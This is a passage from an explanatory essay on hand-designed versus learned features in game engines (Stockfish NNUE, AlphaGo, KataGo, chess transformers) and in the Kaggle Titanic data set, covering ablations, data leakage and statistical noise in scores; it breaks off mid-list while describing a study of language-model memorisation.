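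That takes 512 additions and subtractions per half, while computing the whole layer would take about 10.5 million multiplications. A capture removes one more row. A king move changes every active input in that king's half, so the program recomputes that half from scratch. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, a page on a chess programming wiki, the remaining layers turn the combined 512 numbers into 32, then another 32, then a single score. These layers need about 17,400 multiplications in low-precision whole numbers, which ordinary processors do quickly.

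No input measures mobility, pawn structure or shelter for the king. People did decide to pair every piece with a king, though, and that choice reflects a human judgement about what matters in chess. (Later versions added designed inputs for threats between pieces.)

In August 2020 the Stockfish developers tested the network against the classical formula, using the same alpha-beta search for both:

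| Test | Games | Network won | Network lost | Drawn | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One processor thread, 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 per move | 60,000 | 24,193 | 8,543 | 27,264 | 92.8 ± 2.1 |
| Eight threads, 20 seconds per game plus 0.2 per move | 40,000 | 12,756 | 2,677 | 24,567 | 89.5 ± 2.0 |

The network scored about 63% in both tests, an advantage of about 90 Elo. Both sides had equal time, so this result already accounts for the network's slower evaluation. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that the network ran at about half the speed of the classical formula, so its advantage would have been larger than 90 Elo if both sides had evaluated the same number of positions.

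The test avoids most of the problems that make the AlphaZero match hard to interpret, but it does not completely isolate the effect of the features. The classical evaluation added up its terms with fixed weights for each phase of the game, while in the network the value of one piece can depend on all the others. The two also had different training data. The result therefore measures the gain, in very fast games, from replacing a whole designed evaluation with a learned one.

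*The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*, an expert commentary, describes the new Stockfish as surprisingly better at defending than the old one. This is one observer's impression from private matches on weaker hardware.

### How a network can beat the formula that trained it

The first networks learned from Stockfish. The developers had the program search millions of positions to a moderate depth, using the classical formula to score the end of each line, and trained the networks to predict the scores these searches returned.

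In the example above, the formula alone gives −0.1, while a one-move search finds checkmate. The training label would be a win for White. From enough positions like this, a network can learn that a rook on an open line is dangerous to a king shut in by its own pawns, unless something guards the back row. It can then recognize the danger without playing out the mate, and programmers don't have to write the exception by hand.

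The gain then adds to that of the engine's own search. Write *S<sub>d</sub>*(*V*) for the score after searching *d* moves ahead with evaluation *V* at the ends of the lines. If the network *N* has learned to approximate *S<sub>D</sub>*(*V*), then

$$S_d(N) \approx S_d(S_D(V)) = S_{d+D}(V).$$

If the labels came from eight-move searches, a ten-move search with the network thus approximates an eighteen-move search with the old formula. *Chess AI* calls the network a "search depth multiplier", though in this simplified account the two depths are added. In practice the gain is smaller, because no small network predicts the result of a search perfectly and a slower evaluation reduces the depth the engine can reach in the same time. But each extra move of depth multiplies the number of positions to examine, so even a rough prediction can outweigh the lost speed.

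The first networks learned their own features but still inherited human chess knowledge through their training labels. Later networks relied less on that knowledge. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish 14, released in July 2021, was trained on billions of positions supplied by the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's methods. Choosing training positions has become a specialized skill, and *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) criticizes practitioners for describing their methods only vaguely.

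### The end of the hand-written evaluation

Stockfish kept the classical formula for three more years, mainly for positions that a large material advantage had nearly decided, where the formula's speed mattered more than the network's accuracy. The developers removed the formula in July 2023. In a note that *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) reprints, they described it as "probably the best of its class" but unimportant for the engine's strength. It made up about a quarter of the program's code, and they saw little reason to keep maintaining it. They had also hoped it would lead to new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it had not.

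Removing the classical formula lowered the engine's rating by 2.4, 1.7 and 1.7 Elo in three tests of 100,000 games each. As with the overlapping network components in *Thinking in Depth*, the ablation measured only what the formula added to an engine that already had a better way to evaluate positions, so these small losses do not mean that the formula was nearly worthless.

The developers also thought the removal might encourage work on faster, less accurate networks for some positions. The next release, Stockfish 16.1, included a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, so the engine used a learned evaluation even where the formula's speed had been an advantage.

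Learned evaluation accounts for only part of chess engines' progress. *PAWN* (2026) gives estimated ratings of 2747 for the original Stockfish and 3692 for Stockfish 18. Under the Elo formula, the older program would be expected to score less than half a point in 100 games against the newer one. Much of the gain came from years of improvements to the search and the hand-written evaluation formula before 2020.

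### Playing without search

If a network can replace part of a search, a large enough one might replace all of it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move, which gave 15.3 billion scores. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the scores from a text description of the position. To play, the program scores every legal move and picks the best, without considering the opponent's replies.

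It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games) against human players on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, with every move in the sequence correct. Memorization cannot explain the puzzle result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

Against other programs on the same site, its rating was only 2299. The researchers suggest that ratings earned against people and against programs may not be comparable, that people resign lost positions while programs play on, and that occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs. When the program's top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, it could play on aimlessly without finishing the game, so Stockfish checked the position and chose among those moves.

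Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among programs with and without search. Its ratings are comparable only with each other:

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| 270-million-weight transformer | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | 2711 |

For AlphaZero and Leela, the first column shows the network that evaluates positions, and the second shows the full program with 400 simulations per move. Search added 478 points to one and 440 to the other. The transformer finished 412 points below the Stockfish setting that had produced its training scores, a gap at which the stronger player can expect to score about 91%. Larger networks played better, but with diminishing returns. Going from 9 to 136 million weights added 234 points, and doubling that to 270 million added another 40.

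The Leela team's transformer, described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), used chess-specific adaptations to beat networks of this kind at similar size with less computation. Learned evaluation can therefore replace a good deal of search, but the strongest engines still use both. A network as large as the one Ruoss and colleagues trained would also be too slow for tournaments with limited computing power, where Stockfish's much smaller network can score millions of positions during a search.

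## Do designed inputs still help a network that learns?

Designed inputs can still help a network that learns its own features. In Go and chess, programmers have made networks stronger, or quicker to learn, by adding quantities that a network could in principle have worked out from the board. The evidence suggests that these inputs mainly save computation, which matters most when a program has to run fast.

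### The argument of "The Bitter Lesson"

The best-known argument against relying on such additions comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research and reasons roughly as follows:

1. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, and this always helps in the short term.
2. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more of it becomes available.
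3. Built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Progress levels off, and the knowledge can even get in the way.
4. Search and learning keep improving with more computation, so programs built on them eventually win.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The chess example is less clear-cut than he suggests. He credits Deep Blue's victory to deep search, but the machine also relied on a large hand-written evaluation function.

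Sutton expects designed inputs to help today, so an experiment showing that they do doesn't refute this argument. The dispute is about what happens as training grows. A designed input is also a mild form of built-in knowledge, because training determines how much the network uses it and can set its weights to zero if it is useless.

Designed inputs might improve a network's results by raising the best result it can ever reach, or by saving computation it would otherwise use to work out the same quantities. One could test this by training one network with the inputs and one without until neither improved any further. If the network with designed inputs still did better, that would favour the first explanation; otherwise, the second would be more likely. None of the experiments below continued training to that point, but several give partial evidence.

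### AlphaGo's 48 planes

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. In a ladder, one player threatens capture on every move while the other keeps extending the group to escape. The moves zigzag across the board until they reach the edge or a stone that decides whether the group escapes.

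DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how one of its networks learned to predict the moves of strong human players. The network's input was 48 planes, each a 19 × 19 grid. Some planes marked the stones and how recently each player had placed them. Most of the others gave the liberties of each group, the number of stones a move would capture or endanger, and whether a ladder would work. DeepMind (2017) described some of AlphaGo's inputs as hand-engineered.

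The researchers also trained the same network with fewer planes, then put each version into AlphaGo's search and had it play against the full version:

| Inputs | Planes | Human moves predicted | Games won with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stones | 4 | 47.6% | 15% |
| Also how long ago each move was played | 12 | 54.7% | 34% |
| Also liberties | 20 | 54.7% | 40% |
| Also captures, ladders and the rest | 48 | 55.4% | 50% |

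The last row is 50% because it is the full version itself. The largest jump in accuracy came from the timing of moves, which is new information because the stones alone don't show it. The other 36 planes, nearly all derived features, raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points but increased the share of games won from 34% to 50%, a gain of about 115 Elo.

The extra planes also saved computation. A narrower network, with 128 filters per layer instead of 192, predicted 54.6% of moves when it had all 48 planes. That almost matches the wider network with 12 planes, but the narrower one took 2.8 milliseconds per position instead of 4.8. It also won 53% of its games against the full version, while the wider one with 12 planes won 34%. The times don't include computing the planes, so the true saving is somewhat smaller.

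The designed ladder planes gave AlphaGo's network information about some long ladders that it could not have computed itself, however long it trained. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only a short distance, and AlphaGo's layers together reach 13 points in any direction. The stone that decides a ladder can be farther away than that. Adding layers would remove this limit.

### What AlphaGo Zero's win shows

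AlphaGo Zero dropped nearly all of these inputs. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it 17 planes showing each player's stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it was. It learned entirely by playing against itself. After 40 days of training, it beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11.

The match shows that a network can reach superhuman strength without designed inputs, but not how much those inputs help. Master had the same network architecture and learning algorithm as Zero and used the old handcrafted inputs, but it also started from human games and used fast simulated games to help judge positions. Any of these differences could have held it back. AlphaGo Zero also won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, but that comparison isolates the effect of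 the inputs even less because the network designs also differed. When Silver and colleagues tested the two designs on the same data, the newer type of layer alone added more than 600 Elo.

People still gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, a network structured to match the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position produces an equivalent one. It had to learn everything else by itself, and it was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, which are among the first things beginners learn. An input plane marking working ladders would therefore probably have saved it some training.

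### KataGo's ablation

KataGo, an open-source program that also learns only by self-play, provides a more direct test. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) kept a few designed inputs. They mark groups with one, two or three liberties, stones that a ladder can capture, and "pass-alive" regions, which the opponent cannot take even if the owner passes on every turn. Wu then trained versions of the program for about two days each, leaving a different component out of each version.

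With the same amount of training, the full program had a rating of 1329 and the version without the designed inputs had 1168. The full program needed about 65% as much training to reach 1168, so it reached that rating 1.55 times as fast. The second version also lacked two small adjustments that help end games sooner, so the inputs alone may help slightly less.

The other five components had speed factors between 1.25 and 1.65. The six factors multiply to about 9.1, and without the designed inputs the product would still be about 5.9. Wu concludes that the inputs speed up learning noticeably but account for only a small fraction of KataGo's total improvement. Wu adds that AlphaZero succeeds without such inputs but "is also far from obsoleting them".

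The largest factor, 1.65, came from putting human knowledge into the training targets. KataGo's network predicts the final score and who will own each point on the board, as well as the winner. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership target shows where the mistake was, which the result alone doesn't, so training can correct its judgment of that corner.

A speed factor is easy to compare with Sutton's second step. If the price of computation halves every two years, a factor of 1.55 is equivalent to about 15 months of waiting, so a researcher who cares only about the long run might reasonably leave out the designed inputs. But a program with designed inputs can use the cheaper computation too, so it keeps its advantage unless the factor shrinks towards 1 as training continues. Wu's two-day runs are too short to show whether it does, since KataGo's main run lasted 19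 days.

### Material and bishops in chess

Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, tried something similar with an AlphaZero-style chess program. They started with 39 planes showing the pieces, recent moves and details such as castling rights. They removed two of these, which gave the colour of the player to move and the move number, and added 15 others:

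- the difference in material, with one plane for each kind of piece except the king
- the player's own material, counted in the same way
- all the pieces of each player together
- the pieces giving check
- whether the only bishops left are two on opposite colours, which often leads to a draw
- a checkerboard pattern

A program can compute all of these from the board, but the new set of inputs still raised playing strength by 96.7 ± 30.4 Elo. The network predicted human moves no better than before (58.67% against 58.63%), but its error in predicting game results fell by almost 2%. Each evaluation took about 3% longer.

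Czech and colleagues argue that the extra planes mean the network doesn't have to do these computations itself. This makes sense for material, because a convolutional filter covers only a few squares. The network needs several layers to add up pieces from all over the board, while the new planes provide the total on every square. The checkerboard plane may also help, because a filter uses the same weights everywhere and can't directly distinguish light squares from dark ones.

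That explanation is less convincing for the two planes that each show all of one player's pieces. Each is the sum of six existing planes, which a filter in the first layer can compute easily. Yet the researchers estimated that, of the new planes, these two had the most influence on the network's output. This estimate shows what the trained network uses, but only an ablation would show what it would lose without them.

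The paper's headline gain of up to 180 Elo also includes the effect of a change to the training loss. With the new loss, the network predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, as well as the number of moves left, instead of a single score. Tested separately, that change added 33 ± 19 Elo.

The program also learned from a fixed set of just over a million human games, far fewer than AlphaZero played against itself. A derived feature helps most when examples are scarce, so the gain might be smaller with more data. The researchers conclude that feature engineering remains "forever young". That is a broad conclusion to draw from training on one collection of chess games, though they also found smaller gains in two chess variants.

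### Threat inputs in Stockfish

Stockfish's developers train its network on more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela Chess Zero. Even with that much data, they added new designed inputs to the network in November 2025, which became part of Stockfish 18, released in January 2026.

Each of the new "threat inputs" stands for a pair of pieces on particular squares, where the first piece attacks the square of the second. In the chess position used earlier, Black has a bishop on b7 and White has a pawn on g2. The existing inputs record where each piece stands in relation to the king. But the bishop attacks the pawn only because the four squares between them are empty, so the network had to infer the attack from the absence of other pieces. A single threat input now equals one when the attack exists and zero when something blocks it, though it doesn't indicate whether the attack is good for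 Black.

The developers' notes on the change, which the engine-testing site NCM (2025) reprints, include matches between the new version and the old one:

| Thinking time | Games | New version won | New version lost | Drawn | Approximate gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 63,424 | 16,956 | 16,591 | 29,877 | 2 |
| Long | 27,876 | 7,417 | 7,110 | 13,349 | 4 |
| Very long | 12,458 | 3,353 | 3,102 | 6,003 | 7 |

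The last column is calculated from the scores. The gains are small, with margins of error of one to three points. Each test also stopped as soon as the evidence passed a set threshold, which tends to exaggerate a gain. The new version differed in a few other ways, including minor changes to how it stores numbers. The developers estimated a gain of 13.9 ± 1.9 Elo with long thinking time on ARM processors, a common alternative to the usual desktop chips, so the value of the inputs seems to depend on the machine.

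The gain from threat inputs appears to grow with thinking time. This would be expected if the inputs make evaluation more accurate but slower, because a loss of speed usually weakens an engine less when it has plenty of time. If the inputs only supplied what the engine would have found by searching one move further, the gain might instead shrink, since a longer search finds more threats by itself.

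There is plenty of training data, so the inputs probably help because the network has to be small to run fast. A small network can work out only so much from the positions of the pieces. A larger one might learn to detect threats without the designed inputs, but it would slow down the search. Under a strict speed limit, the two readings are therefore almost the same, because the inputs raise what this small network can achieve by supplying results it would otherwise have to compute.

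Stockfish 19, the next major release, removed some threat inputs as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. The old hand-written formula also scored pawn structure, but its programmers had to decide which structures were good. Now they only choose to include pairs of pawns as inputs, and the network learns which structures are good during training.

According to the release notes, Stockfish 18 was up to 46 Elo stronger than version 17, and version 19 was up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18. These figures cover all the changes in each release, including a heavily revised search in version 18 and, in version 19, new training methods and the removal of the second, smaller network. According to the notes for version 19, the pawn-pair inputs made the engine stronger, but there is no separate figure for them.

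### Built-in knowledge that cannot be ignored

The Go research also includes an example of Sutton's third step, in which built-in knowledge gets in the way, though here the knowledge is a constraint on a network's weights instead of an input. Reflecting a Go board changes nothing important, so Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, forced every filter to be symmetrical. A reflected position would then always produce a reflected answer. This cut the number of separate weights to about an eighth.

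Their medium-sized network predicted 36.77% of professional players' moves. It predicted 34.95% without the forced symmetry and 35.65% without the inputs for liberties, so the symmetry helped more. Two years later, Silver and colleagues reported that forced symmetry hurts larger networks because it stops the filters in the middle layers from detecting asymmetrical patterns. They instead trained AlphaGo's network on reflected and rotated copies of each position, and kept the liberty inputs.

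This suggests that Sutton's warning applies more to constraints than to inputs. Training cannot remove a constraint, whereas a network can learn to ignore an input that is no longer useful, wasting only a little computation.

Loosening an assumption also helped in chess transformers. A transformer treats the board as 64 squares, and in each layer every square collects information from the others. By itself, this step ignores where the squares are, so the designers have to add a position encoding. Many common encodings give more weight to nearby positions. That works well for words and pixels but poorly in chess, where a bishop may matter most to a square at the far end of a diagonal.

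*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* compares three encodings in a network with 6 million weights. The simplest adds a learned list of numbers to each square and predicted 57.44% of the moves chosen by a strong program. Another learns one number for every combination of horizontal and vertical distance, and reached 58.23%. The best, at 59.27%, learns separate lists for every pair of squares. It computes how much square *i* should draw on square *j* from

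$$e_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W^Q + a^Q_{ij})(x_j W^K + a^K_{ij})^\top}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>j</sub>* describe the two squares, *d* is the length of those descriptions, the matrices *W* are learned weights that apply to all squares, and the lists *a<sub>ij</sub>* belong to that pair alone.

Doubling the size of the network adds about 1.5 percentage points, slightly less than replacing the simplest encoding with the best one. The paper takes this as evidence that domain-specific design can largely replace scale. This is less of a challenge to Sutton than it sounds, because the winning encoding contains no facts about chess. It doesn't specify how a bishop moves, and it doesn't assume that nearby squares matter more or that pairs of squares the same distance apart should be treated alike. The designers used their knowledge of chess to remove assumptions that don't suit the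 game, and left the network to learn the rest.

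## What can the Titanic data set show?

The Titanic passenger list is one of the most common practice data sets in machine learning. It is small enough that a reader can follow a feature's effect passenger by passenger, so it is good for showing how hand-engineered features work. It is much less useful for deciding whether they beat learned ones, because its test set has only 418 passengers and most reported gains are too small to distinguish from luck. Stockfish's developers, by contrast, compared two evaluations over 60,000 games.

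### The passengers and the columns

The usual version comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. One file describes 891 passengers and gives their fates. A second file describes another 418, and contestants have to predict who survived. *Revisiting the titanic with PyCaret* (2025), a public notebook, lists what each file contains:

| Column | Missing among the 891 | Missing among the 418 |
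|---|---|---|
| Ticket class, name, sex, ticket number | 0 | 0 |
| Number of siblings and spouses aboard | 0 | 0 |
| Number of parents and children aboard | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 177 | 86 |
| Fare | 0 | 1 |
| Cabin | 687 | 327 |
| Port where the passenger boarded | 2 | 0 |

Of the 891 passengers, 342 (38%) survived. The survival rate was 63% in first class, 47% in second and 24% in third. Kaggle's files leave out the crew. Statistical Consultants' *Titanic Survival Data*, which includes them, lists 711 survivors among the 2,201 people aboard, or 32%.

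Even these "raw" columns reflect somebody's choices. A 1 in the column for siblings and spouses can mean a husband or a brother. The fare is the price of the whole ticket, so three members of the Taussig family who shared a ticket each have a fare of 79.65.

### What rules and models score

A contestant's score is the share of the 418 predictions that are correct. Predicting that everyone dies scores about 62%. Kaggle's sample entry, which predicts that all women survive and all men die, scores 76.6%, or 320 correct predictions. Any model should be compared with this second rule, which uses only one column and no training.

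*Top of the cake*, a newsletter post, describes a neural network that scored 77% on lightly processed columns. The author dropped the passengers' names and used the fastai software library, which turned each categorical column, such as the port, into three learned numbers. With four numeric columns, this gave the network 16 inputs, followed by hidden layers of 200 and 100 units. The network had about 24,000 adjustable numbers to fit to 891 examples. The author had earlier scored 76% with decision forests.

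*Titanic Challenge* (2025) is a diary of one contestant's attempts with random forests, and it shows how unevenly scores move as features are added:

| Version | Score | Passengers right |
|---|---|---|
| Basic columns, with categories coded as numbers | 76.6% | 320 |
| A separate column for each sex and port | 78.5% | 328 |
| Title, deck and number of people on the ticket added | 75.1% | 314 |
| The same features with shallower trees | 78.7% | 329 |
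| Settings chosen by an automatic search | 77.3% | 323 |
| Ticket counts taken from both files, with a bug | 79.7% | 333 |
| The bug fixed | about 78.5% | about 328 |

At first, adding the three designed features made the model predict 14 fewer passengers correctly. With shallower trees, the model with these features predicted one more passenger correctly than the version without them. The best score came from a version with a bug that gave the test passengers other people's ticket counts.

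Both approaches have achieved higher scores. *Predicting Titanic survival with feature engineering and XGBoost* (2020) describes a set of designed features that put boosted trees in the top 4% of entrants. Beijbom (2021), in *A top 3% score in the Kaggle Titanic Challenge using Transformers*, designed no features. He joined the entries of each row into a line of text, passed it through a pretrained language network, and gave the resulting 768 numbers to boosted trees with standard settings. This method predicted 335 passengers correctly (80.1%) and ranked 454th of 14,855. The best score he knew of that seemed honest was 85%, by Chris Deotte, an experienced Kaggle competitor.

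Some notebooks use cross-validation instead of Kaggle's test. They split the labelled passengers into several parts, train a model on all but one part and test it on that part, repeating this for each part. In *the titanic dataset has a twist*, boosted trees on the usual columns reached 81.5% this way and a linear model reached 80.3%. These figures aren't comparable with Kaggle scores. Predicting that everyone dies gets 59.4% in that notebook and 61.6% on the full labelled file, so the notebook must have used only some of the passengers, probably those with a known age.

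### The title in the name

Each name contains a title, as in "Braund, Mr. Owen Harris", and a short program can extract it. The notebook *Titanic Data Exploration* also merges rare titles with common ones, counting "Mlle" as "Miss" and "Mme" as "Mrs". With those merged, and the single "Ms" counted as "Miss", the survival rates are:

| Title | Labelled passengers | Survived | Rate | Rate for everyone aboard |
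|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr | 517 | 81 | 16% | 20% |
| Mrs | 126 | 100 | 79% | 79% |
| Miss | 185 | 130 | 70% | 69% |
| Master | 40 | 23 | 58% | 51% |
| Other | 23 | 8 | 35% | – |

The last column comes from Statistical Consultants, who extracted titles from a public list of survivors and victims. It includes the crew and doesn't merge the rare titles, but it shows the same pattern.

The title "Master" meant a boy, and boys survived far more often than men. The title is most useful when the age is missing. Gerios Moubarek, a third-class passenger who survived, has no age in the file. A common fix is to fill in the median age, 28, but that makes him look like a man in third class, and most of those men died. His title shows that he was a child. The average age of the boys called "Master" is 4.6, against 32.4 for passengers called "Mr", so the average for his title is a much better guess.

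But few passengers are in his position. Only four boys called "Master" have no recorded age in the labelled data, and four in the test file. A model can identify the others from the age column.

Adding the title "Master" to a simple rule gives only six more correct predictions among the 891 labelled passengers, although the feature looks powerful in the table of rates. 233 of 314 women and girls survived, as did 109 of 577 men and boys, so the rule "women survive" gets 701 right, or 78.7%. Changing the prediction for every "Master" to "survives" corrects 23 predictions but makes 17 others wrong, for a total of 707, or 79.3%.

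A model can learn that the title "Master" goes with survival without knowing what it means, because it has 40 examples. In *the titanic dataset has a twist*, a linear model given only which words occurred in each name, and not their meanings, reached 79.6%, less than two points below boosted trees on the usual columns. Outside knowledge matters more for rare titles. "Dona" occurs only in the test file, so a model can't learn anything about it from the labelled file, while a person knows that it belongs to a noblewoman.

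In *Data Cleaning For "Titanic"*, Zheng tried to fill in missing ages with neural networks, using each passenger's title and family details as inputs. The networks explained less than half of the variation in age. Zheng then found that the 53 boys called "Master" with known ages had only 17 different combinations of inputs among them. A boy of eight and a boy of ten could have identical inputs. Zheng concludes that neural networks don't suit the task, but any method would have to give two boys with identical inputs the same age, at best something like their average.

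### Family size

Family size is a derived feature:

$$\text{family size} = \text{siblings and spouses} + \text{parents and children} + 1.$$

A linear model can form this sum by giving both columns the same weight. Like body mass index, the sum is more useful to a decision tree, because members of one family can have different values in each column. In the labelled file, Mrs Ford and her son William each have one sibling or spouse and three parents or children aboard, while her daughters Robina and Doolina have two of each. All four belong to the same family of five, so a split on family size keeps them together, but a split on either original column can separate the mother from her daughters.

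The sum also makes it easier to detect that survival rose and then fell with family size. Of the passengers with no relatives aboard, 30% survived, compared with 51% of those with relatives. But *Titanic Data Exploration* shows that in third class, survival was higher for people with up to three relatives and much lower for those with four or more. A model therefore needs to treat small families differently from both people travelling alone and large families, which takes two cut-offs on family size but a more complicated set of splits on the original columns.

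Part of the gap between 30% and 51% is due to sex rather than family size, because most men travelled alone and most men died. In first and second class, women's chances of survival hardly varied with family size. The raw difference therefore overstates what the feature can add to a model that already uses sex and class.

*Squeezing more points from the Titanic dataset*, a follow-up to *Top of the cake*, tests both features, passenger title and family size, on the same network. Adding the title raised the score by about half a percentage point. Replacing the two family columns with a single family size then gave the best result so far. Unusually for a designed feature, family size removes information, since the total no longer distinguishes a wife from a daughter. With so few examples, having less to overfit may be worth that loss. However, the gains may be partly luck, because each feature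 was tried with only one random starting point for the network, and fixing that starting point beforehand had itself lowered the score slightly.

### What happened to a passenger's companions

The two features above use only the passenger's own row, but a cross-row feature can use data about the people who travelled with them. *Titanic Data Exploration* finds 344 labelled passengers who share a ticket with at least one other labelled passenger, and those on the same ticket often had the same outcome.

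All four Fords in the labelled file died, including nine-year-old Robina. The rule "women survive" is wrong for Mrs Ford and both daughters. In first class, all four Carters survived, including the father. But some families were split. Mrs Laroche and her small daughter survived while her husband died. This was common, so a wife's survival is little help in predicting her husband's. On the Allisons' ticket, the mother and a two-year-old girl died, while the baby boy and Alice Cleaver, who travelled with the family, survived.

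A simple version of the feature is the share of a passenger's companions who survived:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{|G_i|} \sum_{j \in G_i} y_j,$$

where *G<sub>i</sub>* is the set of other labelled passengers on passenger *i*'s ticket, and *y<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if passenger *j* survived and 0 otherwise. For each of the Fords it is 0, and for each of the Carters it is 1. Passengers without labelled companions have no value. A shared surname can serve in place of a shared ticket, though common surnames will join strangers.

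A network that processes one row at a time can't compute whether a passenger's companions survived. Suppose two girls have the same class, age, fare and family size, but one girl's companions died and the other's survived. The network receives the same numbers for both girls, so it must give the same answer, however many layers it has. A network that is also given surnames or ticket numbers could memorise that the Fords died, but most groups that share a surname or ticket have only two or three labelled members to learn from. Some newer models read other labelled rows when they make a prediction, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

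Deotte's published method relied heavily on this kind of feature, grouping women and boys who travelled together. It scored about 85%, predicting about 35 more passengers correctly than the rule "women survive". This is much larger than the small gains described above.

The feature works only because Kaggle's split put some members of many travelling parties in the labelled file and others in the test file. Anyone predicting survival before the ship sailed, or on a different ship, would not know who survived. So part of the 85% reflects how Kaggle divided this passenger list.

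### How the companion feature can leak the answer

The formula leaves out passenger *i*'s own fate. If a program mistakenly averaged over everyone on the ticket, the average for each of the 547 labelled passengers who share a ticket with no other labelled passenger would be that passenger's own label. A model trained on this column could copy it and look almost perfect on those passengers. In the test file, the column could not include passengers' own labels, and the model would have learned little else.

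Leaving out the passenger's own fate removes most of the problem but not all of it. Of the three Laroches, the mother and daughter survived and the father died. The mother and daughter both have a value of 0.5, because each had one companion who survived and one who didn't. The father's value is 1, because both of his companions survived. All three rows have the same fare, 41.5792, so a tree deep enough to pick out that fare can learn that 0.5 means survival and 1 means death. This is the reverse of the real pattern and comes entirely from leaving out each passenger's own fate.

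Computing each passenger's value from other portions of the training data, as *TabPrep* does for its group averages, makes this trick harder to learn. In cross-validation, computing the feature from all 891 passengers' outcomes before splitting the data leaks the held-out passengers' outcomes into their companions' training rows. Recomputing the feature in every round, using only outcomes from the training part, prevents this leak.

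Counting the people on a ticket doesn't use the survival labels, so it can't leak them. But *Titanic Challenge* reports a different problem. If a family is split between the training and test files and the program counts each file separately, the family looks smaller than it was. Counting over both files fixes this, but the model then depends on having the whole test list in advance.

### How much of a score is luck

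Suppose a model would be right about 78% of the time on a very large number of similar passengers. On 418 of them, its score would vary by a typical amount, the standard error, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{418}} \approx 0.020,$$

or two percentage points, which is about 8.5 passengers. Scores anywhere from 74% to 82% would be unsurprising. The rule "women survive" gives a feel for this. It scores 78.7% on the labelled passengers and 76.6% on the test passengers, although it learned nothing from either.

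The contestants' scores are much closer together than that. The leaderboard had 16,172 entries in 2025, according to *Titanic Challenge*. The lower quartile was 320 passengers predicted correctly, the median 324 and the upper quartile 325. The top 5% began at about 333, nine passengers above the median.

The standard error overstates the uncertainty in a comparison of two models tested on the same passengers, because a test set with many hard cases lowers both scores. A paired test avoids this by counting only the passengers on whom the models disagree. Exactly one model is right about each of these passengers, and if the models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the right one.

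If a new feature gains half a percentage point, or two passengers, by changing 30 predictions, then 16 of the changes were right and 14 were wrong. Thirty coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 86% of the time. To be unlikely at the usual 5% level, the split would have to be at least 21 to 9, a gain of 12 passengers or 2.9 points. Even in the best case, where the feature changed only two predictions and both changes were right, the gain could easily be chance, since two coin tosses match half the time. The smallest result that passes is six changes, all of them right, so no gain below six passengers, or 1.4 points, can pass this test on Kaggle's 418 test passengers.

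Kaggle doesn't reveal which predictions were right, but a contestant can still run the test. The number of passengers on whom two submissions disagree, together with the difference between their scores, is enough to work out how many of those passengers each submission got right. *Squeezing more points from the Titanic dataset* doesn't report the number of disagreements behind its half-point gain from passengers' titles, but a gain of two passengers would fail the test whatever that number was.

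### Why the best of many submissions is misleading

Contestants submit many times and tend to remember their best score. Suppose someone tries 20 versions of a model that are all equally good, and each version changes a different 30 of the original predictions. Each change is as likely to help as to hurt, so a version's score typically moves by √30, or about 5.5 passengers. On average, the best of the 20 will get about ten more passengers right than the original. That is a gain of 2.4 percentage points by chance, enough to take a median contestant into the top 5%. Real versions overlap more, so the effect is smaller but in the same direction. The buggy ticket counts in *Titanic Challenge* are probably an example of this.

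Many contests limit how closely entrants can fit their models to the test cases by ranking final entries on cases whose results stay hidden until the end. The Titanic contest never closes, and its published scores correspond to whole numbers of passengers out of all 418, so no test passengers are held back for a final ranking.

Cross-validation can have the same problem. The automatic search in *Titanic Challenge* tried 210 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best cross-validated accuracy, 83.7%. On Kaggle's test, that combination scored 77.3%, lower than the settings it replaced. Choosing the best of 210 probably explains part of that drop. Some of the rest may come from the test passengers being harder to predict, as the result for "women survive" suggests.

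### Perfect scores and memorised passengers

The first few hundred places on the 2025 leaderboard had scores of 100%. No model could achieve this from these columns alone, since survival depended partly on chance. But the test file gives the passengers' names, and their fates are public, so anyone can look up the answers. Contestants can also work out the answers without looking them up, by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rises or falls.

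Language models can have the answers without anyone meaning to cheat. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models of the time, had memorised well-known tables. They used three tests on the Titanic data:

- They showed the model the first rows of the file and asked for the next ones, word for word.
- They did the same from random places in the file.
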